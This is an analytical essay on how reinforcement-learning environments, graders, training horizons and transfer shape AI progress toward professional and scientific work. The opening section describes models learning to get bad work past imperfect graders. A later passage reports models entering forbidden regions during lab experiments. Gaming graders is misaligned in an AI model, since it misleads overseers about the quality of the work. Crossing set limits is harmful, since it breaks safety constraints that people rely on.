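With a grader error rate of 2%, if half the model's attempts are good, 98% of the attempts the grader accepts are good, and its mistakes hardly matter. If one attempt in a hundred is good, only about a third of the accepted attempts are good. At one in a thousand, the share falls to about 5%, so the model would mostly learn to get bad work past the grader. The same judge model can therefore be useful for tasks that the model has nearly mastered and harmful for tasks far beyond its ability. The error rate will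 also rise above 2% if, as Karpathy expects, the model finds more and more answers that the grader overrates.

This explains how training on code could succeed despite such faulty tests. Developers choose tasks that the model sometimes completes. Test suites are often wrong, but a random bad program rarely passes them. Imperfect grading has slowed progress in programming and made that progress harder to measure, but hasn't prevented it.

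Legal memos and similar professional work are harder to grade, mainly because grading them accurately takes a lot of expert time. Given enough time, an experienced lawyer can find most of the mistakes in a memo and check whether a cheaper grader finds them too. Preference models and rubrics save some of that time, but their grades are approximate. Nothing in the research on rubrics suggests that such work is impossible to grade, though much of the evidence comes from tests that also rely on model judges.

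The evidence covers much less of what worried greghb and Ngo. An expert who reads a research proposal can tell whether the author knows the field, has considered alternatives and has said what result would count as failure. A rubric can include these criteria, and training on it would probably produce better-written proposals. But good researchers often disagree about whether the direction deserves five years of work, which is a separate question. Management decisions pose the same difficulty, since colleagues can judge the reasons for a decision but not yet its consequences.

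Developers could test graders on old proposals whose results we now know. But language models' training data covers many of those results, so a grader might recognise the famous successes without being able to judge research. Proposals that nobody funded have no results to compare. Research judgement may still be possible to grade, but nobody has demonstrated a grader that can do it. A more detailed rubric wouldn't supply the missing information, which comes from carrying out the research or seeing how a decision turns out, and that can take years.

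## Whether slow and physical tasks can be practised often enough

Suppose a developer could grade research directions perfectly, but only by waiting five years to see how each one turned out. Those grades would be almost useless for training, because a model improves over many rounds of feedback, and a hundred rounds would take 500 years. Cotra's forecast accounts for part of this problem with the training horizon, the time a model must think before it gets useful feedback.

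### The training horizon

Cotra, whose own term is "effective horizon length", measures the horizon in subjective time, in which one second is however long the model takes to process what a person would process in a second. In her formula,

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

the horizon is H, so if nothing else changes, doubling it doubles the cost of training.

Cotra applies the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 10¹¹ operations per second (F) and 3 × 10⁹ adjustable numbers (P). Her values for K and α are 1,700 and 0.8, so the model would need feedback about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ times:

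10¹¹ × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

At the prices she assumed for 2020, this would cost about $200 million. The same model would cost about $4 million with a horizon of one minute, and more than $100 billion with a horizon of a month of thinking.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability by comparing animals over months or years of life. To find out which of two models is better at learning a job over a year, a developer may have to let both spend a subjective year learning it.

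Most work combines quick skills with slow ones, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. One of Cotra's models has ten timescales, from one second to about 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the training goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra could not tell which was closer to the truth.

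Cotra expected developers to run long-horizon models thousands of times faster than a person thinks, so a model might do years' worth of thinking about a theorem in a few hours. But faster thinking doesn't make a tumour grow faster for the model studying it. Similarly, an investor might spend a week deciding whether to back a company, then wait seven years to find out if the decision was right. Cotra counts such cases as a reason for training to need less compute, because the model only has to run during the week. The developer still has to wait seven years for the result, so a task that needs little compute by her formula can be nearly impossible to practise.

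### Many attempts at once, few in succession

The model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail, so the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | At least one success in 64 attempts | In 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
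| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

At a 0.1% success rate, the developer would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. For a programming task, the developer can make more attempts by starting more containers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes hours or sometimes days. At $1,000 each, 2,300 experiments would cost $2.3 million.

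Anyone who can pay can get enough attempts by running them in parallel, but the results don't arrive any sooner. The model makes different mistakes after each update, so the next batch should come from the updated model. If the outcome takes a month, 100 successive updates take 100 months, or more than eight years, whether a batch contains 64 attempts or 64,000.

A developer could start a new batch every day without waiting for the previous one to finish. After the first month, results would arrive daily, and 100 updates would take a little over four months. But each result would come from a version of the model about 30 updates out of date, so it would be less useful for deciding how to change the current version. Laboratories already do a mild form of this. SemiAnalysis describes training systems that update the weights while slow attempts are still running, which can double the number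 of updates in a given time.

A physical task can allow thousands of attempts but only a few rounds of feedback. *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Robots tested the mixtures and sent back the measurements. The system tested 36,000 mixtures over six months, but in only six rounds. At that pace, a hundred rounds would take more than eight years.

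Six rounds of experiments were enough to cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. According to Buntz, GPT-5 analysed the data after each round and formed new hypotheses, which is different from adjusting its weights. A model that can reason about its results may need far fewer rounds than one that learns only from scores.

### How little a long attempt teaches

A long attempt also yields little information for the computation it uses. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning (RL) and from pre-training. Once pre-training is well under way, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for the whole attempt. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt,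 and Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half might take a model a million. By that estimate, RL on long tasks provides about a millionth as much information per token as pre-training.

An attempt judged only as a success or failure yields at most one bit of information, and it averages that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% success rate, an attempt yields about 0.14 bits on average, because failure is the expected result. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that training models to manage month-long projects would provide "one bit of learning per month".

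That phrase is right for a single attempt, but a developer running 10,000 projects at once could get up to 10,000 bits a month. So Ord's argument is mainly about expense, which is a separate problem from waiting for successive updates and adds to it.

Ord also points out that some bits of information are worth more than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. A model that has already read a lot about programming may need relatively few bits to learn which of its habits work. Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and training on text may fall short of them by a different amount than training on the outcomes of attempts.

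There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning scales poorly. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference, the computation a model uses while answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. His essay *How well does RL scale?* extends the comparison to pre-training. A hundredfold increase in pre-training is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference, so matching it would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

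Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. METR's time horizon has also kept lengthening since Ord wrote. Low information per attempt evidently hasn't stopped progress on tasks lasting hours, at least in software. It would slow progress much more on tasks lasting months, because each attempt costs more and developers can afford far fewer.

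### Ways to shorten the wait

Cotra listed several ways in which researchers might use quick feedback to teach models skills that play out over a long time. One is to teach a model brief steps of reasoning, have it string many of them together to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. AlphaZero learned board games like this. It searched through possible moves to improve on its initial choice, then trained to make the better choice without searching. But every game also ended in a definite win, loss or draw, which provided a check on the training, whereas a long chain of reasoning about whether to sell a company produces only an opinion.

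Short practice was enough for OpenAI's program to reach a high level in the team video game Dota. A game lasts around 20 minutes, but the program trained with a horizon of only about two. According to Cotra, its fast combat was so strong that it made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Something similar might happen in occupations where most of the value comes from doing many short tasks well. It is less likely in running a company, where handling every meeting well doesn't make up for a bad strategy.

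Cotra also raises a more hopeful possibility, that the slow part of a skill may be simple. A robot might need a million one-step lessons to learn to control a complicated body, but only a hundred lessons of 10,000 steps each to learn that walking left eventually brings a reward. The average horizon would then be only about two steps. This would help a great deal with jobs whose long-term rules are few and stable, but nobody has shown that research judgement depends on rules of that kind.

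Developers can also score intermediate steps. SemiAnalysis suggests dividing laboratory work into stages and scoring each one separately, with rubrics to judge whether the step was sound. Cotra compares this kind of feedback to adults praising children for brushing their teeth. Adults can reward the habit immediately, decades before its full benefits appear, only because they already know it works. Similarly, a senior scientist can reward a well-designed control experiment because scientists already know that good controls are useful. But the scientist can only predict whether a five-year project will succeed, so rewarding the choice of project teaches the model to make choices that senior scientists like.

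A related approach trains a second model to predict the outcome. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI research, where testing a proposed improvement properly means training a whole model. The researchers collect records of real experiments, and a language model uses them to predict how much each new proposal would help. One call to this predictor replaces a training run. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train another model to make proposals with high predicted gains, ranking repeated proposals below all valid new ones.

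This could save a lot of time in fields with many past results. But the model may learn to make proposals that the predictor overrates, which is the weakness Karpathy described in graders. To catch this, the developers would have to keep running some of the experiments, and if a result takes three years, each correction to the predictor would take that long too.

### Practising on old experiments

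Developers can sometimes use results from past experiments instead of waiting for new ones. In *ProTEUS* (2026), a model searches for improved versions of proteins by choosing 30 variants in each of five rounds. Biologists had already measured the variants, so the researchers could look up each result. A model can practise on a set of measurements like this as often as the developer likes, much as it could with a simulator.

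Recorded measurements can replace new experiments in training only where people have measured nearly everything the model might try. A protein of 150 amino acids has 2,850 variants that differ by one amino acid, since there are 19 alternatives at each position, and about four million that differ by two. Managers and scientists choose among options that nobody could list, so nobody could test them all in advance.

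Most archives are much patchier. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) uses old recordings of xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells, to study how they respond to an electrical pulse. Before a model can learn to control their behaviour, the researchers have to separate the pulse's effects from what the xenobots would have done anyway. This is harder with company records, because firms rarely test the opposite decision under the same conditions.

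Published science has its own gaps. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded the materials company Periodic Labs, describes them in *ChatGPT co-creator Liam Fedus: After mathematics, AI should go to the laboratory* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Synced. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out important details of how researchers made a material, and they almost never report failures. A model trained only on such papers would learn from data in which nearly every experiment works. Fedus concluded that an AI scientist has to do real experiments, and his company built a laboratory for them.

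### Simulators and real equipment

Robotics is the most natural use of simulated practice because we understand physics better than we understand people. Cotra suggested that robots could learn factory work such as gluing, folding and tying knots partly in simulation, and gave the example of OpenAI's robot hand for the Rubik's cube. Its developers varied properties of the simulation, such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the real world would resemble one more variation. This saves wear on real robots, but it depends on the developers varying the right properties.

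Laboratory equipment presents a similar difficulty. Synced's *The “ultimate exam” for AI scientists* (2026) describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which language models directed 4,079 real experiments at two automated sites, on tasks such as matching colours and adjusting recipes that depend on acidity. Among the models that completed every part, GPT 5.5 scored highest, with 41.19 out of 100. In one set of tasks, the developers told the models which regions they must not enter while searching for a good result. Almost all the models entered them, and none met the full safety standard.

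The equipment also drifted, so a device told to dispense a fixed volume of liquid would gradually dispense a different one. The models adjusted their later choices to compensate, but they seldom identified the device as the cause or requested recalibration. A simulator that always dispenses the right volume would give them no practice at handling drift.

The organisers therefore pair each laboratory with a digital twin, a simulation of its particular equipment. A model can try many plans in the twin and send the best to the real machines, whose results are then used to correct the twin. This is a sensible way to use scarce experiments, and it could turn the exam into a training environment. But the first round of tests took 46,626 minutes, more than a month of machine time. At 64 attempts per task, its 4,079 experiments would have covered only 63 tasks. The organisers had also chosen tasks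 partly because they were cheap and gave quick results.

AI can generate ideas so much faster than laboratories can test them that most will never be tested. Synced's article on the exam mentions a project in which Anthropic's Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Scientists tested 211, or about one in 1,500, and 17 bound to their target well enough. A protein that binds may still fail as a treatment, and testing whether it works takes much longer.

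### Learning from laboratory results

In most laboratory projects so far, a model has used experimental feedback without training on it. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes one such project, in which GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that chemists use to build drug-like molecules. An automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 representative reactions by hand, 11 improved. People wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and corrected some procedures, so the result doesn't show what the model would have achieved alone.

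Periodic Labs has trained a model, Periodic Neon, on its own laboratory data. Neon has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a material are arranged. Periodic says that Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra at this, but the only evidence is the company's own test. Interpreting a pattern is also a short task with an answer that chemists can often check, unlike choosing which material to spend two years on.

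Physical experiments yield more than a pass or a fail. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic said that one experiment can produce gigabytes of data. A model can learn from this data by predicting the measurements, much as it learns from text in pre-training. That weakens Ord's argument as it applies to laboratory science, though data from one experiment provides little evidence about whether a different experiment would have been a better choice. Fedus also found that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret, so for a while more experiments would not have helped.

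Practising often enough is harder in biology than in materials science. Fedus chose materials partly because experiments are fairly quick and good simulators already exist for many of them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedical tests that are slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI systems in medicine would have to reason over days to months and learn from delayed and noisy results.

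AI models may be able to learn more from each result. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested language models on CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find which ones affect a cell in some way. Models from several families made better choices when given the results of earlier rounds than when the results were withheld. A system trained specifically to use such feedback did better still. An earlier study found that several models mostly did not respond to experimental feedback, so this ability may be recent.

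### What remains slow

Together, these methods let a model train on a large part of slow work. It can practise the hours of work inside a month-long project, and it can rehearse laboratory procedures in a simulator before using real equipment. Where good records exist, it can learn to predict results that would otherwise take weeks.

Workarounds help much less with skills whose outcomes arrive late, such as choosing a research programme, building an organisation, developing people over several years or steering a drug through clinical trials. Patients and employees can't be sped up, and nobody has a simulator of them that could replace the real outcome. The records are sparse and don't show what the alternatives would have produced. Scores given before the outcome is known mostly reproduce what experts already believe, which may be enough to match an average expert but gives no clear way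 to find out where the experts are wrong.

People learn to do slow work from few results. A manager whose decisions take three years to play out sees the results of only about ten successive decisions in a thirty-year career, and learns the rest from colleagues, other people's cases and thinking about what went wrong. A learner needs a hundred updates only if it gets very little out of each result. Developers might therefore use fast experiments to train models to learn well from a few results, and then use those models on slow work. This would avoid most of the waiting, provided the ability carries over.

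## Whether skills carry over to tasks that have no environment

How many environments developers need depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks a model didn't practise. If practice at programming also made a model a better manager, a few good environments might be enough. If it only made the model a better programmer, developers would need an environment for every skill, including those nobody can yet grade.

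Ngo's main evidence for the hard paths hypothesis was that programs that mastered chess and Go could do almost nothing else. The hypothesis was also one of the central reasons Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had expected AGI later than many others who worked on deep learning. GPT-3 was so general that Shah gave more weight to the idea that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and he brought his forecast forward. Ngo moved in the same direction.

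GPT-3 could translate and write simple programs without separate training in either. But its training text contained plenty of translations and programs, so its range of skills may have come mostly from the range of the text rather than from transfer between tasks. This matters because text can only cover skills that people have already written about, whereas transfer might extend to others. Every later experiment on transfer is also harder to interpret, since a task that is new to the experimenter may not be new to the model.

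### Changing the rules

The easiest way to test transfer is to change one rule of a task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 11 billion weights on a card game in which it had to write an equation that makes 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed instructions to navigate a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

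The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples.

| Test with the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The model trained by imitation had presumably learned to answer with compass directions whatever its instructions were. That is a problem for skills that lack a grader, because developers fall back on imitation to teach them. The results for reinforcement learning are only modestly encouraging, since it raised the score on the changed card game by just 3.5 points, and counting a king as 13 is a small change to a game the model had already practised.

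A harder test is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics. For most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and another by imitating a larger model's solutions.

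| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming by 11 points and did not harm the other skills. The enormous rise in planning is suspicious, though, because both methods produced the same rise and mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model most of what it needed for planning. The original model may have been able to plan but unable to present its answers in the required form. If so, part of the measured transfer comes from learning to format answers.

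The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier experiment. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. So a developer can't tell from a model's success on the trained subject whether its other skills will improve or get worse.

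### Moving to another environment

Exam questions are still very different from work that takes many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were a simulated web shop, a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, household chores described in text, and a grid world where the model moves around and handles objects.

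Skills carried over well within an environment but hardly at all to other environments. A model that practised only the easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on the hard ones. Across ten training runs (five environments, two model sizes), models gained an average of about 46 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. One model trained in the grid world fell from 29% to 10% in the web shop, while another trained on search rose from 29% to 47% there.

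If these small gains added up, which nobody has shown, training in about 14 other environments would help as much as training in the target environment. Xi and colleagues found that models could train in several environments one after another without forgetting much, and that mixing environments gave good results overall. Their models had only 3 billion and 7 billion weights, so larger models may transfer more of their skills.

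*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports much broader transfer for a related skill, predicting how an environment will respond to an action. Training a model to predict what a command line would print raised its score on that task by 14.2 points. Its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for software projects, 11.8 for web searches and 5.0 for calls to other programs. The researchers conclude that the model learned general facts about environments, such as how errors spread. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may already have had most of this knowledge and only needed to learn to use it.

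How well a skill carries over seems to depend heavily on what the model read during pre-training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compares training on mathematics, science, puzzles and formal logic. Models that practised logic scored about 97% on the logic test, while models that practised other subjects mostly stalled at around 30%. Practice in other subjects improved puzzle scores little or not at all. The researchers suspect that pre-training text contains too little logic and too few puzzles for practice in other subjects to build on. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of environments, likewise attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science to their heavy coverage in pre-training.

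On this account, management and research judgement are odd cases because pre-training covers them only in part. Pre-training data includes thousands of books about management, but those books mostly leave out the daily messages and meetings. Similarly, scientific papers mostly leave out the projects their authors decided against.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the most relevant experiment for these skills because it separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the grader. Some models practised checkable problems, and others practised open-ended conversation, which a preference model scored. Practising conversation also greatly improved reasoning and programming. Practising checkable problems improved reasoning, but its benefit to conversation levelled off far below what direct practice achieved. A developer with many programming environments and no management environment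 would therefore be relying on the weaker direction of transfer.

Developers can at least choose environments that transfer well. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two features that help, which are how much information the model has to take in about the state of the environment and how much planning its tasks require. Neither feature makes a grader more expensive, so developers could design programming environments to help with other work too. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much training in one subject helps in others, and uses that estimate to choose what to train a model on next. This works only for subjects that already have training tasks, because the benefit is measured on those tasks.

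### New abilities or more reliable old ones

It isn't clear that reinforcement learning gives a model new skills that could carry over to other tasks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when allowed one attempt, but fewer when allowed dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

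Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt. With 128 attempts, it will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving each is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

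Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one test, the original model had solved 25 problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. They concluded that current methods make a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. If they are right, an environment can bring out existing skills but cannot supply one that pre-training left out entirely.

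Cheng and colleagues found that training can either narrow or widen the range of problems a model can solve. In mathematics they mostly saw the same narrowing. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen very rarely solved at first, training on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also compared the model's strategies on 240 questions, using 16 answers to each from before training and 16 from after. The number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that such a strategy was new to the model, since it might have appeared in the next hundred.

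Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model chooses. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B both work on all the related training problems while C never does. In their idealised version of training, C disappears and A and B keep their relative proportions, so the model now uses A 62.5% of the time (50 ÷ 80). The training therefore helps with a new task that needs A, but makes a new task that needs C impossible, even though the model could sometimes do it before.

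This would explain why practice on the same problems can help one skill and damage another. It also suggests that relying on checkable tasks is risky. Training on mathematics rewards a model for settling on a method and pursuing it to a definite answer. If good management often requires leaving a question open until more information arrives, practice that improves a model's mathematics could make it worse at management. Nobody has tested this case.

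All these studies used fairly small models and, by the standards of AI companies, little training. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and longer interaction with environments might produce abilities they did not see. Finding out whether that has happened requires looking at the largest models, whose developers reveal far less about the tasks they trained them on.

### Games nobody has seen before

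ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test how well AI copes with the unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, set up a small game studio to make 135 games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and uses no words or numbers. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking squares, then apply what they have learned in harder levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the studio kept only games that at least two of them finished.

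The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level. Companies can see 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the rest private and designed them to differ from the public ones, so that practicing on the public games would help less.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with a second set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels in the second set-up. It recorded where objects were and what it planned to do with them, using a compact notation it invented for each game.

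Better memory explains part of the rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older moves, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on the same games. Some of the early failures therefore came from forgetting, and are weak evidence of whether the model could learn a new game.

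Memory can't explain all of the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two set-ups. But even on the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. Either Astra is much better at learning unfamiliar games or it had practised on games like these.

The foundation had warned that a company could have a model invent thousands of similar games, play them and learn from the successful attempts, without ever seeing a private one. It believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, deliberately or not. Those tests use grids of coloured squares, which the model receives as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3, which matches the foundation's numbering, although its instructions hadn't mentioned that numbering.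 OpenAI says the memory settings it used for Astra don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves open whether Astra's training included similar games.

Even if it did, Astra must have learned more than a fixed set of games. The foundation designed every game to differ from the others, and checked this by testing whether one short program could solve two of them. If a model practises on a thousand invented games and can then learn a new one faster than most people, it has acquired a fairly general skill. Slow work also requires this kind of skill, because it involves learning a lot from little experience.

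But these games are close to ideal training environments, because they have fixed rules and a definite end, and software can run and score them in moments. Astra's result therefore shows how far skills can carry over among tasks that developers could have turned into environments, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that they could not. ARC Prize expresses a similar reservation and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

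### Persuasion and office work

Persuasion is a better test because it has no obvious environment. A developer can't rerun a conversation with the same voter 64 times from the same starting point. Yet *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers.

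Success with persuasion is the best evidence that a model can surpass experts at a social skill without a training environment like those for programming. Pre-training text is full of speeches, advertisements and arguments, many of them followed by replies that show how people reacted. Training on human preferences also rewards answers that people like, which is close to rewarding answers that convince them. The results of persuasion also come quickly. A researcher can ask people for their opinion before and after a ten-minute conversation, or count what they donate. There is plenty of text about management too, but a manager's results arrive years later, so success with persuasion is only weak evidence that models will surpass experts at management.

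Operating a computer is the opposite case, because developers have built many environments for it and models still often fail. OSWorld 2.0 tests models on long tasks in ordinary desktop software, and in June 2026 the full-completion rate was 20.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on a part of the test that needs no internet connection, but that score includes credit for unfinished tasks. A model that did nine-tenths of every task would score 90% by that method and 0% for full completion, so these figures don't show how much Astra improved on the June result.

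The length of a task could by itself account for much of its difficulty. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 30-step task only 21% of the time, even if it has practised every step. More environments would help only if they made the model more reliable or better at noticing its own mistakes. Models can be persuasive even though few environments train persuasion, and they can still be unreliable at office work, which has many environments. The supply of environments is therefore a poor guide to which skills models have.

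It may be a better guide to which skills improve fastest. OpenAI published scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Recent software vulnerabilities (writing working attacks) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
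| HealthBench Professional (medical conversations) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra gained most on tasks where a program can usually check the result, for example by running an attack to see whether it works. It gained little in medical conversation and design, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. A general increase in intelligence would probably have produced a more even improvement. OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", which may explain the rise on AutomationBench.

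Software engineering is an exception to the pattern, because it has more environments than almost any other kind of work, but the DeepSWE score hardly moved. A few points are also harder to gain on some tests than on others, and OpenAI chose which tests to publish. With these reservations, the table fits the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that current models can automate a field when pre-training covers it well and its answers can be checked exactly.

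The results on software vulnerabilities show why it is hard to tell how much of this is transfer. Astra scored 100% on an older set of vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those in training, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities discovered in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap is a reason to be wary of any high score on material that was public before the model finished training. Still, Astra can't have read about the newer vulnerabilities, so the 39% does show transfer to new examples of a practised skill.

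The evidence so far suggests that skills transfer well between tasks of the same kind, and to some extent between related subjects that pre-training covers well. They seem to transfer only weakly from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, though most of the controlled experiments used small models. A model trained only on programming and mathematics would probably write sensible advice on managing a team, because its pre-training data contains so much of it, but would improve only slowly at managing one.

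Weak transfer could still help a great deal where an environment exists but the model almost always fails in it. If practice elsewhere raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 2%, most batches of 64 attempts will contain a success to learn from, and training can begin. Somebody would still have to build the environments, and for research judgement or management they would also have to find a way to score the attempts.

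## What environments cost, and whether AI can build them

If skills transfer only weakly, developers need many environments, and the length of the delay depends partly on how quickly they can buy or build them. A market for environments already exists, and its prices give a rough idea of how many a developer could afford.

### What AI companies pay

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. A copy of an ordinary website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, an office messaging program. An AI company pays four or five times as much if it wants to be the only buyer.

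These are small sums for a large AI company. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which it can reuse for later models. Three hundred of them at $20,000 each would cost $6 million.

The computing power to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a company that sells environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain where Mechanize's figure comes from. They expected an attempt to average 500,000 tokens before long, and priced these at the $15 per million that customers paid for the output of the Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts at each task, and five training runs that use it, the cost is:

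500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize concludes that cheap tasks are a false economy, because a $100 task that teaches the model little wastes far more than $100 of computation. In August 2025 it predicted that within about a year AI companies would spend a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on tasks that software generates in bulk. Mechanize would profit from that shift, and its estimate is probably too high because a retail price includes the seller's margin. Greenblatt guessed that a hard programming task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or roughly $10 to $1,000 in total.

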